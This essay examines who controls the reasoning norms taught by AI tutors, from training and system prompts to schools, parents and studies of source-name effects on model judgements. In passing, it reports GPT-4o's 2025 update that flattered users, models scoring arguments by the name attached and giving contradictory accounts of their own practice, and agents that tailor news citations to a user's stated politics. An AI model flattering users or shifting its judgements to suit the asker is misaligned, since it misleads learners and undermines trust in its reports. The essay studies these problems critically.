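# Who controls the reasoning norms that AI tutors and assistants teach

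## How AI came to teach people to reason

An AI tutor is a language model set up to help people learn. Some tutors are school products that a teacher can supervise, and others are study modes inside general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Pupils bring them algebra and essay drafts, as well as questions that adults disagree about or that leave pupils unsure whom to trust. When a tutor helps with such a question, it shows the pupil a way to approach it, including what to check first, whom to believe and when to stop looking.

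Teachers, textbooks and news programmes have long taught people how to reason. Over the past three years, a handful of companies have begun to do the same through AI tutors and assistants, reaching millions of learners in many countries.

### From text predictor to tutor

A language model is a program that predicts text. The company that trains it, called the developer, has it repeatedly guess what comes next in an enormous body of writing. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The trained model can continue almost any document in the same style, whether a physics lecture or a thread on a conspiracy forum. It has learned many ways of arguing and has no consistent default among them.

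The habit comes from post-training, the later stage of training, when the developer teaches the model how to behave in conversation. Typically the developer trains the model on good example answers, then rewards it for producing answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Suppose the graders tend to mark an answer up when it cites a health agency and down when it is noncommittal. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model learns to answer the way they prefer by default. Developers often describe the behaviour they want in a written behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but the model also learns preferences from the grading that nobody wrote down.

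The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the learner usually doesn't see. For example, the model might be instructed to act as a patient maths tutor for twelve-year-olds, follow a certain syllabus and hold back the final answer. The prompt is normally written by the operator, which is the company, school or ministry that builds or runs a tutor on a developer's model. Sometimes the developer is also the operator, as OpenAI is when a student opens ChatGPT at home.

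ChatGPT's study mode shows the layers at work. *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that when the feature launched on 29 July 2025, it ran on custom system instructions that OpenAI had written with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. The instructions told the model to ask guiding questions and give hints instead of the answer. OpenAI chose this approach because it could revise instructions quickly, though it accepted that the model's behaviour would be somewhat inconsistent. It planned to train the same behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. Because instructions affect only the product that includes them, training would have a wider effect, extending the behaviour to every product that operators build on those models unless they managed to override it.

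Which layer matters more probably depends on the question being asked. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) found that in Peru, the quality of results depended less on the model's sophistication than on the teaching frameworks, instructions and rubrics around it. That finding concerns the quality of support and leaves open whether an operator's instructions also determine subtler things, such as which sources the tutor treats as reliable when nobody has told it which to trust.

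### A lesson with no opinion in it

Suppose a fourteen-year-old reads online that her town's water company hid a test showing lead in the supply, and she asks her tutor whether the story is true. The tutor asks who published it, suggests she look for a second outlet that did its own reporting, and points out that the article mentions a test report without linking to it, but gives no verdict. She comes back with a statement from the regional health agency that the water is safe. The tutor replies that an official statement usually carries more weight than a single unsourced article, and asks what she thinks now.

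The pupil has learned a set of reasoning norms, which are rules about how to form beliefs. These norms are that a publisher's identity matters, that a missing document counts against a claim, and that an agency outranks a local website. The tutor has not expressed a substantive view about the water, such as "the water is safe." A substantive view is a position on a particular question of fact, value or policy.

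A second tutor, just as neutral in tone, might have begun by asking who stood to lose money if the story were true, then mentioned that agencies are sometimes slow to admit a problem and suggested that she ask the neighbours or send a sample to a laboratory. Neither tutor has an opinion about the water, yet the two pupils would probably leave with different beliefs and would go on differing the next time residents and officials disagreed. Both approaches are defensible. The first pupil gets to the truth faster if the agency is honest and competent, and the second does if it is covering something up.

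A tutor that declines to give a view still teaches a rule about how to form beliefs. Telling a pupil to make up her own mind implies that the question is a matter of personal judgement, which is poor guidance for a question about lead in drinking water.

### What companies have promised and what pupils use

Announcements about AI in schools run well ahead of its use in classrooms, as the largest one shows. On 11 December 2025 xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, said it would deploy its chatbot Grok across more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, for more than one million students. Newsday's report of the deal noted that earlier that year xAI had been taking down Grok posts that appeared to include praise of Adolf Hitler. In April 2026, Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) still described the scheme as "expected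 to reach" its target. In late August Musk posted "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador". President Nayib Bukele promised great news within a week but gave no details, according to *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026).

Bukele's announcement covered a broader program than Grok. He said that pupils at 171 public schools in a pilot had matched the 2022 averages of Germany and Sweden on PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test that individual schools can take. Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026) reports that the pilot had run for a little over a year, so it began months before the xAI agreement. The wider reform started with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). El Salvador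 in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs alongside Grok among the tools involved.

The scores also provide little evidence about AI. The test covered 1,198 pupils, about seven per school. Answering critics two days later, Bukele said that the schools were not a representative sample. They had joined because they had adequate buildings, internet connections and willing communities. According to Carranza's *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (2026), he added that teacher training and other support came with the tutors, so nobody could credit the tutors alone. The national PISA results followed on 8 September. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) puts the country's averages between 346 and 385 points across the three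 subjects, up two to twelve points since 2022.

As of autumn 2026, the reform operates in more than 1,000 schools, roughly a fifth of the number xAI named. Bukele wants it in every public school by about March 2028, a few months after xAI's own deadline. The expansion is funded in part by a US$501 million loan for grades 2 to 11, which the World Bank (2026) approved in March in a press release that names no AI company. None of these accounts includes a count of the pupils who use Grok itself, which matters mainly for working out whose post-training is shaping the lessons.

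Kazakhstan's programme is better documented and more modest. Singer (2026), in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* in the New York Times, reports that a Kazakh financial services company arranged in November 2025 for 165,000 educators to receive ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's service for schools and universities. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) reported that over 84,000 educators had completed training and that 44,000 active users, roughly a quarter of the educators in the original plan, had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. Each active user sent an average of about 34 prompts, or one a day. Because these users are teachers, any norms the model carries reach Kazakh pupils indirectly, through lessons and worksheets that a teacher has had the chance to correct.

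Less evidence is available for the United Arab Emirates. Singer also reports that Microsoft said in November 2025 it would supply AI tools and training to more than 200,000 students and educators there. That figure covers planned supply, and it does not separate students from educators or tools from training. The country also belongs to OpenAI's Education for Countries programme, but OpenAI's May 2026 update includes no usage numbers for it.

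The largest number of pupils in that update is in Jordan, where OpenAI says over one million students have "engaged" with an assistant called Siraj. "Engaged" could mean anything from taking daily lessons to logging in once. In Estonia, ChatGPT Edu reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to alter the service so that it would respond to pupils' queries with questions. Iceland gave several hundred teachers access to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude but kept pupils off them for the time being, partly from worry about what pupils would stop doing for themselves.

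OpenAI did not need any ministry's agreement to release study mode. It opened the feature to logged-in users, including free users, on the day it was announced, and any student can switch it off mid-conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's total audience at more than 900 million people a week. It has not said what share of them use study mode, but even the ordinary assistant does a lot of teaching. In a passage about Singapore, OpenAI estimated that around 43% of ChatGPT use by 18- to 24-year-olds relates to learning.

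The American nonprofit Khan Academy launched an AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. Three years later the nonprofit's founder, Sal Khan, conceded that the first version "did not change student learning as much as many of us hoped". In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he attributes much of this to design. The early tutor was separate from the exercises, so a pupil had to notice that she needed help and then work out how to ask for it. The new one is built into the practice problems and prompts her to explain how she reached her answer. Khan rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring failed. He cites rising maths scores in Newark, New Jersey, but pupils there used Khan Academy as a whole, so the scores can't show what the tutor contributed.

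Khan says that Khanmigo probed the reasoning of pupils who did engage and "pushed back on logical fallacies". Hardly anyone would object to that in a maths lesson, but in other subjects somebody has to decide what counts as a fallacy. Most lists of fallacies include appeal to authority, yet most teachers advise pupils to trust the relevant experts when they can't check a claim themselves.

It remains uncertain whether any of these tutors improves learning. The evidence for human tutoring is strong. Stanford SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor* cites average achievement gains of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations. But that evidence comes from live, human-led teaching, and there is less of it for tutoring with less human involvement. Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, calls the research on how AI can help students "extremely limited". Exam scores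 also would not show whether a tutor had changed how pupils decide what to believe.

### How a tutor differs from a textbook or a broadcast

Societies already have ways to monitor those who teach the young and inform the public. Most of them rely on features of textbooks and broadcasts that AI tutors lack.

Every pupil in a class gets the same textbook, and a parent can read it. A broadcast reaches everyone at once, and anyone who thinks it unfair can record it and complain. An AI tutor speaks to one learner in private, and its answers vary with how she phrases the question, what she has said before and some randomness in how the model picks its words. A parent who reads one conversation therefore learns little about the next. Operators can store the conversations, which in principle gives them a fuller record than any school has of its lessons, but outsiders do not usually see it.

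AI tutors can also change faster than printed books, which stay the same until the next edition. A developer or operator can alter a tutor overnight, and pupils who log in the next morning may not notice.

AI differs from a human teacher mostly in scale. Human teachers also talk to pupils privately and adapt to each of them, but teachers differ from one another, and over twelve years of schooling a pupil meets enough of them for their quirks to partly cancel out. One model may serve many countries. OpenAI's education programme alone lists partners in nine countries, from Trinidad and Tobago to Singapore. Each can localise the product, but a habit that post-training instils may turn up in all of them together.

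Some of this helps the learner. She can argue with an AI tutor or ask it for the best case on the other side, which she can't do with a textbook. A developer can also correct a tutor's mistake for every user in a day.

The central question is whether an AI tutor can teach methods of reasoning without passing on its developer's opinions, and who should decide which methods it teaches. The proposed safeguards are governance, disclosure and pluralism. Governance means rules on who may set or change a tutor's reasoning norms and who answers for the result. For the girl with the water story, it would determine whether a company, a school or a ministry chose how much weight the tutor gives the health agency. Disclosure means publishing the instructions, specifications and test results, so that her parents or a researcher could find out that someone had made that choice. Pluralism means giving her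 access to several defensible views or reasoning norms, perhaps by having one tutor show her both approaches or by ensuring that schools have more than one tutor to choose from. All three safeguards would be easier to design if people agreed on where a rule for weighing evidence ends and an opinion begins.

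## Can methods of reasoning be separated from opinions?

A rough way to tell a reasoning norm from a substantive view is to ask whether a pupil could apply it to a question its author had never heard of. She can use "check who published it" to assess a rumour that starts next year, but she can only agree or disagree with "the water is safe".

Some sentences both make a factual claim and teach a method of reasoning. A pupil who believes that "health agencies usually get water safety right" also has a rule for deciding whom to trust in the next dispute. Most rules about whom to trust rest on a factual claim of this sort.

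A developer that would rather stay out of its users' opinions can reason as follows:

1. Methods of reasoning favour no particular conclusion.
2. The tutor teaches only methods of reasoning.
3. Therefore the tutor imposes no views on its pupils.

Premise 1 is harmless if it means only that no method contains a conclusion. "Check who published it", for example, doesn't mention water. But the last step requires the stronger claim that pupils who learn different sound methods end up with the same beliefs once they have seen the same evidence.

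### The same evidence, different verdicts

Suppose Ruth and Omar read the same report that a company hid a test result. They agree that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Before reading it, Ruth gave the claim a 50% chance of being true. Omar gave it 10%, because he has seen many such rumours turn out to be unfounded.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, is easiest to apply in odds. The reader multiplies her starting odds by the strength of the evidence, which is 4 for both Ruth and Omar. Ruth's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and Omar's go from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%, without either of them making a mistake.

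Ruth and Omar could each have a lenient or a strict tutor. The lenient tutor teaches pupils to accept a claim once it is more likely than not, and the strict tutor teaches them to wait until it is at least 90% likely. Ruth would accept the claim if she had the lenient tutor and leave it open if she had the strict one, even though her evidence and her 80% estimate would be the same. Omar wouldn't accept it yet with either tutor. A second independent report of the same strength would raise his estimate to 64%, so he would then accept the claim if he had the lenient tutor. With the strict tutor, he would need four reports in all.

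How probable a claim must be before someone accepts it depends on how bad each possible error would be, which logic doesn't determine. A 50% threshold suits someone who thinks accepting a false claim is as bad as missing a true one, and a 90% threshold suits someone who thinks it is nine times worse. A parent deciding whether a toddler should drink the tap water might reasonably act on a 10% chance of danger, because missing a real danger is far worse than a false alarm. A tutor that teaches one threshold for every question is therefore teaching a judgment about which errors are worse, and the pupil will probably mistake that judgment for rigour.

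Rules about sources have the same effect. Suppose an outlet that cares about the facts would run this story 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which gives the ratio of four. A warier tutor teaches pupils to assume a 50% chance that the outlet would have run the story whether or not it was true. The figures then become 90% and 60%, and the ratio drops to 1.5.

| Evidence | Ruth (starts at 50%) | Omar (starts at 10%) |
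|---|---|---|
| One report, at face value | 80% | 31% |
| One report, discounted | 60% | 14% |
| Two independent reports, at face value | 94% | 64% |
| Two independent reports, discounted | 69% | 20% |

After two reports, Ruth passes the strict tutor's 90% threshold only if she takes the reports at face value, and Omar passes even the lenient tutor's 50% threshold only if he does the same.

A tutor that expresses no opinion about the company can move a pupil even further by teaching her how much to defer to experts. Suppose Ruth has read one report and thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true when the experts in the field announce that it is false. If her tutor has taught her that such a consensus is nineteen times as likely when a claim is false as when it is true, her estimate falls to 17%. If it has taught her to treat the consensus as one more institutional opinion, only twice as likely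 when a claim is false, her estimate falls to 67% and she still thinks the claim is probably true.

### Norms that outcomes can test

So the strong reading of the first premise is false. It doesn't follow that reasoning norms are a matter of taste, and there is a good case that they aren't.

A teacher can check whether a pupil's reasoning is consistent and well calibrated without sharing her politics. A pupil who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance should, by her own figures, be willing to pay 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She would then spend £1.20 and collect £1 whatever the weather, so her figures are inconsistent. Calibration means matching confidence to how often one is right. To check it, a teacher can collect all the claims that a pupil held at 80% and count how many turned out true, which should be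 about four in five.

Much of what divided Ruth and Omar can also be checked. Omar's 10% is a guess about how often such rumours are true, which someone could look up. Someone could also check an outlet's record to see whether it runs stories regardless of the facts, and the record of experts in a field to see how reliable they are. Evidence also tends to reduce the effect of different starting points. If both take five independent reports at face value, Ruth ends up at 99.9% and Omar at 99.1%.

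But that convergence depends on a shared norm about sources. If Omar discounts the reports and Ruth doesn't, the same five reports leave her almost certain and him at 46%. A study of the outlets' records might show which of them is right, but somebody would have to judge which past stories were false, and on contested subjects Ruth and Omar may distrust the judge too.

Checking answers against outcomes has other limits. A pupil who answers "50%" to every item in a quiz with equal numbers of true and false statements is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. Many questions never produce an outcome to check against, including most moral questions and whether a successful cover-up took place. A track record also can't set the threshold, because the threshold reflects how much each mistake matters. Consistency and calibration are the standards a developer can most easily defend. They cover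 much of the reasoning taught in a maths lesson, but they leave many questions unsettled in a conversation about whom to believe.

### Is critical thinking neutral?

Philosophers of education have argued about this for decades in debates over critical thinking, whose best-known defender is the American philosopher Harvey Siegel. *Educating Reason* (Siegel, 1985) defines a critical thinker as a rational person, someone who grasps which reasons bear on a judgement and weighs them properly. Siegel gave three grounds for making this an aim of schooling. The first is that teachers owe pupils respect, which includes respecting their right to demand reasons. The second is that schools should prepare children to run their own lives, whatever those lives turn out to be. The third is that education initiates pupils into traditions such as science and history, which have each developed their own standards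 for judging reasons.

Siegel also addressed the objection that these aims merely reflect a prior commitment to a liberal, Western outlook, and that every ideology decides for itself what counts as a reason. He replied that nobody can state this objection coherently without relying on standards of rationality independent of ideology, so a critic who offers good reasons for thinking that all reasons are ideological undercuts her own case.

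Hanan Alexander (1996), in *Rationality and Redemption*, argued that the reply is circular because it works only on a critic who already cares about having good reasons. It has no effect on a critic who says that her beliefs, like her native language, come from her upbringing. Siegel (1996), in *Can Reasons for Rationality Be Redeemed?*, answered that Alexander had confused two senses of "convince". An argument can give real support to its conclusion and still fail to change a stubborn listener's mind. Siegel also argued that anyone who seriously rejects rationality as mistaken has to use rationality to do so.

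Siegel seems to have the stronger argument, but it defends only the norm that beliefs should be supported by reasons. It doesn't help in choosing between the lenient tutor and the strict one, since both offer reasons, or in deciding how much a health agency's word should count.

Alexander's own position would be more awkward for a developer. He also supports critical thinking, but as a means to a moral end, a society of free, intelligent people who answer for their choices. If he is right, a tutor that teaches critical thinking does pass on a view about how people should live, even if most liberal democracies share it. Two of Siegel's three grounds, respect and self-sufficiency, are also moral. In *New Work on Critical Thinking*, Siegel (2015) readily agreed that critical thinking is fundamentally normative. He denies that this makes it parochial, and in *Education's Epistemology*, Siegel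 (2021) defends it as an ideal for all cultures.

Siegel also offers a test that a tutor's designers could use. Small children absorb norms before they can assess them, so every upbringing involves some teaching without reasons. He distinguishes this from indoctrination by asking whether the child can later hold the norm for good reasons rather than out of habit. Alexander doubts that the commitment to reason itself could pass this test, but narrower norms can. A pupil who has learned to rank an agency above a local website should be able to ask the tutor why, get an answer about testing methods and track records, and reject the rule if the answer is poor.

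Other critics, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, object to the content of critical thinking courses. Jane Roland Martin and Barbara Thayer-Bacon argue that these courses favour distance from a subject over closeness to it, and Thayer-Bacon adds that they favour doubting over believing and solitary thought over collaboration. Richard Paul worried that drilling students in analysing single arguments makes them better sophists, quick to find fault with positions they already dislike. Any tutor that corrects fallacies one at a time, as Khan says Khanmigo did, runs this risk. These critics mostly want to broaden critical thinking to include more dialogue between opposing outlooks, and few want to drop it.

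John McPeck argued that the norms of good thinking vary by subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* gives the example that solving a differential equation has little in common with authenticating a Picasso. Robert Ennis replied that some principles, such as testing a hypothesis by what it predicts, hold across many fields. Both points seem right, and McPeck's is quite relevant to a general assistant, which may apply one trained habit to chemistry, history and religion. *Critical Thinking* traces the discipline mainly to Anglo-American philosophy and its concern with whether statements are true, but notes that critical thinkers may also assess a statement's usefulness or religious value.

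A tutor that tells every pupil to think things through for herself is taking a side in a philosophical dispute. Michael Huemer, in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), compares three ways of handling a controversy: accept the experts' conclusions, weigh the evidence oneself, or give up on finding the answer. Teachers of critical thinking recommend weighing the evidence, but Huemer argues that deferring or giving up is usually better. Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, lists unrestricted critical thinking among the causes of conspiracy belief and distrust of experts. Their critics answer that sensible deference also requires critical thinking, because a person has to work out whom to trust.

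### What models do with the name at the top

The second premise was that the tutor teaches only methods. A calculator comes close to that because, as Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out in *The calculator analogy*, it does the calculation and leaves the student to frame the problem and interpret the result. A language model can do all three. Before it recommends a method, it may already have framed the water story as a question about chemistry or about whether officials lie. People can also aim a general-sounding method at one target, as in American campaigns for "critical analysis" of evolution.

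Another difficulty is that a model may not follow the method it recommends. In the closest study of this, *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Michele Loi of the University of Milan asks how the name attached to an argument changes a model's judgement of it.

He began with an exploratory audit, running 26 evaluations between December 2025 and January 2026, 21 with German political sources and five with Swiss ones. He tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fifteen runs and OpenAI's GPT-4o in eleven. In each run, a second model showed the tested model a short policy argument and prompted it to rate the argument's strength from 0 to 1, with reasons. The second model then presented the same text under a series of names, usually including politicians and think tanks from different sides.

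In some runs the rating changed a lot depending on the named source. Sonnet 4 rated an argument about the security risks of AI 0.65 with no source named, 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity office and 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. The rating for an argument to keep Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to a leader of the centre-left SPD, and the stated reason was that the position didn't fit her party. But the rating for an argument to loosen the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. This time the stated reason was that the mismatch suggested the case must be strong.

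The model also gave incompatible descriptions of its own practice. At the end of one conversation it wrote that an argument's strength has nothing to do with who makes it, and at the end of another that it is important to consider the source. Either can be good advice, but the model never explained when each applies, so a pupil who read both would not know which to use.

Loi is right to treat the audit only as a source of hypotheses. The model usually gave a run's ratings one after another in the same conversation, so it could compare each with the previous one, and the order of the names may have affected the ratings. In eight runs the ratings did not change, and the logs don't show why.

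He then ran a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, publishing the design before collecting the data. It used six fixed texts, two opposing ones on each of three topics: American AI policy, the German borrowing limit and Swiss nuclear energy. Each text appeared under paired names, and each rating came from a separate request that did not include the model's other answers. The study produced 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and Jev, an automated evaluator with its own scoring rubric.

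The clearest result comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, where the effect of a group's name depended on the argument attributed to it. Sol gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans, a student group. A civil-rights argument scored 0.742 under CODEPINK's name and 0.721 under the College Republicans' name. A general preference for one group would have changed both arguments' scores equally, and a weaker argument would have scored lower by the same amount under both names. Even together, these two effects can't explain why the College Republicans' name scored 0.28 higher on one argument and 0.02 lower on the other.

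Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sol each showed an effect of this kind larger than 0.05 on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below that level on every pair that Loi tested, but this doesn't prove that sources don't affect them.

The most likely explanation is that the models gave an argument a lower score when it seemed out of character for its supposed author. For the argument attributed to CODEPINK, the model's written evaluation included doubts about whether the group had really made it. Those doubts about authorship are sensible, but they don't make the argument weaker. Loi thinks such doubts influenced the score for strength.

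The design can't establish this because it did not vary expected position separately from familiarity, credibility or expertise. Loi also read the written evaluations for only five pairs, which he chose after collecting the data, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score. Every text appeared with a name, so the results don't show whether CODEPINK lowered the score or the College Republicans raised it. The study did not test models while they were tutoring, and it doesn't show a bias against one political side. In one comparison, Sonnet 4.5 treated two sources differently even though Loi had placed them on the same side of the debate.

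*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents that cite news articles, found that citations shifted to the right when the user claimed to be a Republican or to distrust the media, and slightly to the left when the user claimed to be a Democrat. In effect, the agents' rule for choosing sources depended on who was asking. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave several older models the same arguments for and against a policy, and most of them disagreed widely about which side's arguments were stronger. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) pairs the same wrong answer with notes that claim increasing authority, up to "According to the verified source", and treats deference to a source as separate from agreement with the user. If the two are separate, a model trained not to flatter pupils may still defer too much to sources labelled as authoritative.

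People also let source labels sway their judgement. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues swayed human judgements of fallacies more than those of language models. Among participants who had correctly identified the source label, material credited to a human received an average rating of 3.90, compared with 3.14 for material credited to an AI. Human teachers are therefore not an unbiased standard against which to compare AI tutors. A tutor that was less swayed by names than a person is could even improve a pupil's habits, though somebody would still have trained that tendency into the tutor.

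### Platonic and Liberal constitutions

Loi wants developers to write down when models should take sources into account, rather than have models ignore them. He calls this document an epistemic constitution, by analogy with the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models' conduct, and he describes two ways to draft one.

A "Platonic" constitution assumes that there is a correct standard of reasoning and that designers can specify it. The model judges arguments on their logic and evidence, and by default disregards who made them. A "Liberal" constitution (the term is unrelated to party politics) does not privilege any standpoint. It sets procedures for inquiry and leaves the conclusions open. A norm qualifies if nobody who wants a cooperative, self-correcting environment for inquiry could reasonably reject it.

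Loi accepts that the Platonic rule is right for a mathematical proof, which readers can check without knowing who wrote it. But most of what people tell a model is testimony that it cannot check. If the water company admitted finding lead, the admission would be better evidence than the same words from a campaigner, because admitting it would harm the company. A tutor that ignored names would lose that evidence. Loi also doubts that designers could list all the right rules in advance, since speaking against one's own side harms the speaker more in some settings than in others.

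His Liberal constitution has eight principles:

- Transparency: show the reasons, evidence and judgements about sources behind an assessment.
- Costly signal crediting: give extra weight to testimony that really costs the speaker something, where the cost is a reason to trust it.
- Challenge-responsiveness: answer objections with reasons.
- Revisability: change a policy when the reasons require it, and not under social pressure alone.
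- Calibration: express neither more nor less confidence than the evidence warrants.
- Provenance: distinguish what comes from training, inference, the conversation or an outside search.
- Representation fairness: describe opposing positions without distorting or omitting them.
- Gaming resistance: give the same assessment when only the framing of the question changes.

Four orientations guide how the model handles testimony. It should work out what position it would expect the speaker to take, and what the speaker would lose by departing from it. It should judge separately the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source and the likelihood that the source really said it. It should also consider who is in a position to know, including itself. For example, an oncologist has better access than a nutritionist to the facts about chemotherapy. Separating the judgements about argument,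 source and attribution is probably the most useful of the four for teaching. A tutor could tell a pupil that an argument is sound and the group it is attributed to is knowledgeable, but that the quotation looks fake.

Loi concedes that a sophisticated version of the Platonic approach could include rules about expertise and testimony against interest. A defender could add that such rules may be crude, but a school can read them and check whether the tutor follows them. Under the Liberal constitution, two systems could follow every norm and still reach different judgements, which Loi considers appropriate. But a parent whose children got different answers would struggle to tell whether the difference was permitted or a fault.

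The Liberal constitution also contains views of its own. Loi acknowledges that crediting costly signals rests on a substantive claim about evidence, and he notes that persuasion manuals advise admitting a small weakness to seem honest. A model's idea of what a group would normally say may be a stereotype, so he wants it based on documented commitments. The test of reasonable rejection has a deeper problem, similar to the one Alexander found in Siegel. Only people who already want self-correcting inquiry have a veto, so a community that settles questions by scripture or its elders' word has none, and someone at the developer has to decide which objections are reasonable. Loi also leaves open whether current training methods could produce a model that follows this constitution.

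### Google DeepMind's criteria

Researchers at an AI developer, working in Google DeepMind and Google Research, make their own proposal in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an epistemic agent as a system that pursues goals such as finding out what is true, does so without continuous human input, and shapes what other people know. It lists educator among the roles such systems might fill.

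They set three conditions for trusting an AI agent. The first is competence, which experts should test in each field before the agent goes into wide use. Competence includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, explaining why a debate exists, and recognising a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe disputes it. The second is falsifiability, which means the agent should show its evidence, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would prove its conclusion wrong. The third is epistemically virtuous behaviour, which means being truthful, honest about the limits of its knowledge, and ready to revise its views.

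The agent should also serve its users' longer-term interest in thinking for themselves. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the agent might ask a student what she thinks of her essay's structure before offering to write the essay.

The outcome tests described earlier can be applied to some of this. Examiners can score factual accuracy and compare a model's stated confidence with its results. Falsifiability is harder to test because current models' explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, as the paper acknowledges. Recognising a firm consensus requires first deciding whose agreement counts. *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors* (Tanchuk and Taylor, 2025) gives five criteria for trusting AI tutors. One is accuracy, but the other four (motivation, inclusivity, accountability and two-way transparency) depend much more on how people and institutions behave.

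Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model is not an epistemic agent. In their account, it completes patterns of text, and its users feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it. If so, teachers have a reason to make pupils do the judging. The question of norms remains, though, because a pupil can pick up a rule from a text whether or not its producer believes anything.

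In the DeepMind paper, Marchal and colleagues note that norms of evidence and authority vary considerably between cultures, which limits any universal standard. They warn that agents with similar training could spread a single way of framing problems and weighing evidence. Their example of a hard case is a user who wants to explore the flat-Earth theory. The agent may lend the theory credibility if it simply obliges her, or seem pedantic if it keeps correcting her. They suggest a few fixed limits to protect the public, such as refusing to incite violence. Otherwise, the agent would add the scientific context by default and leave the user in control. They also suggest that the legitimacy of such norms may depend on public participation by experts, educators and communities in setting them, rather than on directives from AI developers.

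## Who can change what a tutor teaches

Public participation would be a departure from current practice. A tutor's reasoning norms usually change because a developer retrains a model or someone at an operator edits a page of instructions.

Someone controls a tutor if they can change its reasoning norms without having to persuade anyone else. In the case of the girl with the water story, anyone who could make the tutor stop ranking the health agency above a local website in this way has control. Influence is weaker because it depends on persuasion. A newspaper that criticises the tutor for trusting agencies too readily may get the developer to retrain it, but the developer can also ignore the criticism. Legal responsibility means having to answer to a court or regulator for what the tutor does, and it can fall on someone with very little control. For example, a school may have a duty to treat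 political questions fairly while using a model it cannot retrain.

It also matters who would notice a change, since nobody can object to one they haven't noticed.

### From the training data to the learner

The developer first chooses the training data, including which books, websites and transcripts the model learns from and how often each appears. These choices affect which arguments the model can reproduce fluently. Everyone who publishes online has a little influence over the data, but only the developer can add or drop a source. Outsiders would rarely notice such a change, and even the developer's staff would struggle to trace one of the model's habits to particular documents.

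In post-training, researchers and graders shape the model's defaults, such as how soon it gives a verdict and whether it gives way when a user objects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) began as a set of guidelines for the people who produce training material. Researchers and graders can also change a norm by accident. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter its users, which the Model Spec discouraged. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users noticed quickly because the flattery was blatant, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. They would have been much less likely to notice if the same process had made the model slightly more likely to accept official statements.

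According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the company's behaviour specification, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI publishes the specification, so anyone can compare two versions. New wording does not affect a tutor until OpenAI trains a model on the behaviour, and even then the model may not follow it. The company usually writes the text up to three months ahead of what its models do.

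An employee can rewrite the developer's own system prompt in minutes and change every conversation in a product. Learners would notice only if the answers became strange or someone got the model to print its instructions.

Operators write a further prompt for their own tutors and often supply a content library, a collection of documents that the tutor searches before it answers. The library can matter more than the prompt. A tutor that advises pupils to compare two sources will teach only a limited form of that habit if a ministry wrote every document in the library. The operator's staff know what the library contains, and a school could ask them, but a pupil would have to guess from what the tutor cites.

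The largest decision schools can make is which product to use. They may then be able to set who can use it, for which subjects, and whether it can search the web. Pupils will notice when a feature disappears, but they may not notice what they no longer read as a result.

Parents have similar but more limited control at home. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that automatically applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system judges to be under 18. Parents who link their accounts can change settings such as the hours when study mode is on by default, but none of the controls OpenAI describes changes how the tutor weighs evidence. *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (Ticong, 2026) reports that parents still cannot read private chats. This also makes it hard for them to notice if someone else changes how the tutor weighs evidence.

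A teacher can't change the model's defaults, but she can set the task, tell the class that the tutor was wrong and send them to find a source it missed. Her changes affect one classroom, and everyone in it knows about them. A learner can ask for the opposing case, tell the tutor to stop hedging, or close it and ask a relative, and others may never know she did. But she has to realise that there is something to change, and a fourteen-year-old who has used only one tutor has little to compare it with.

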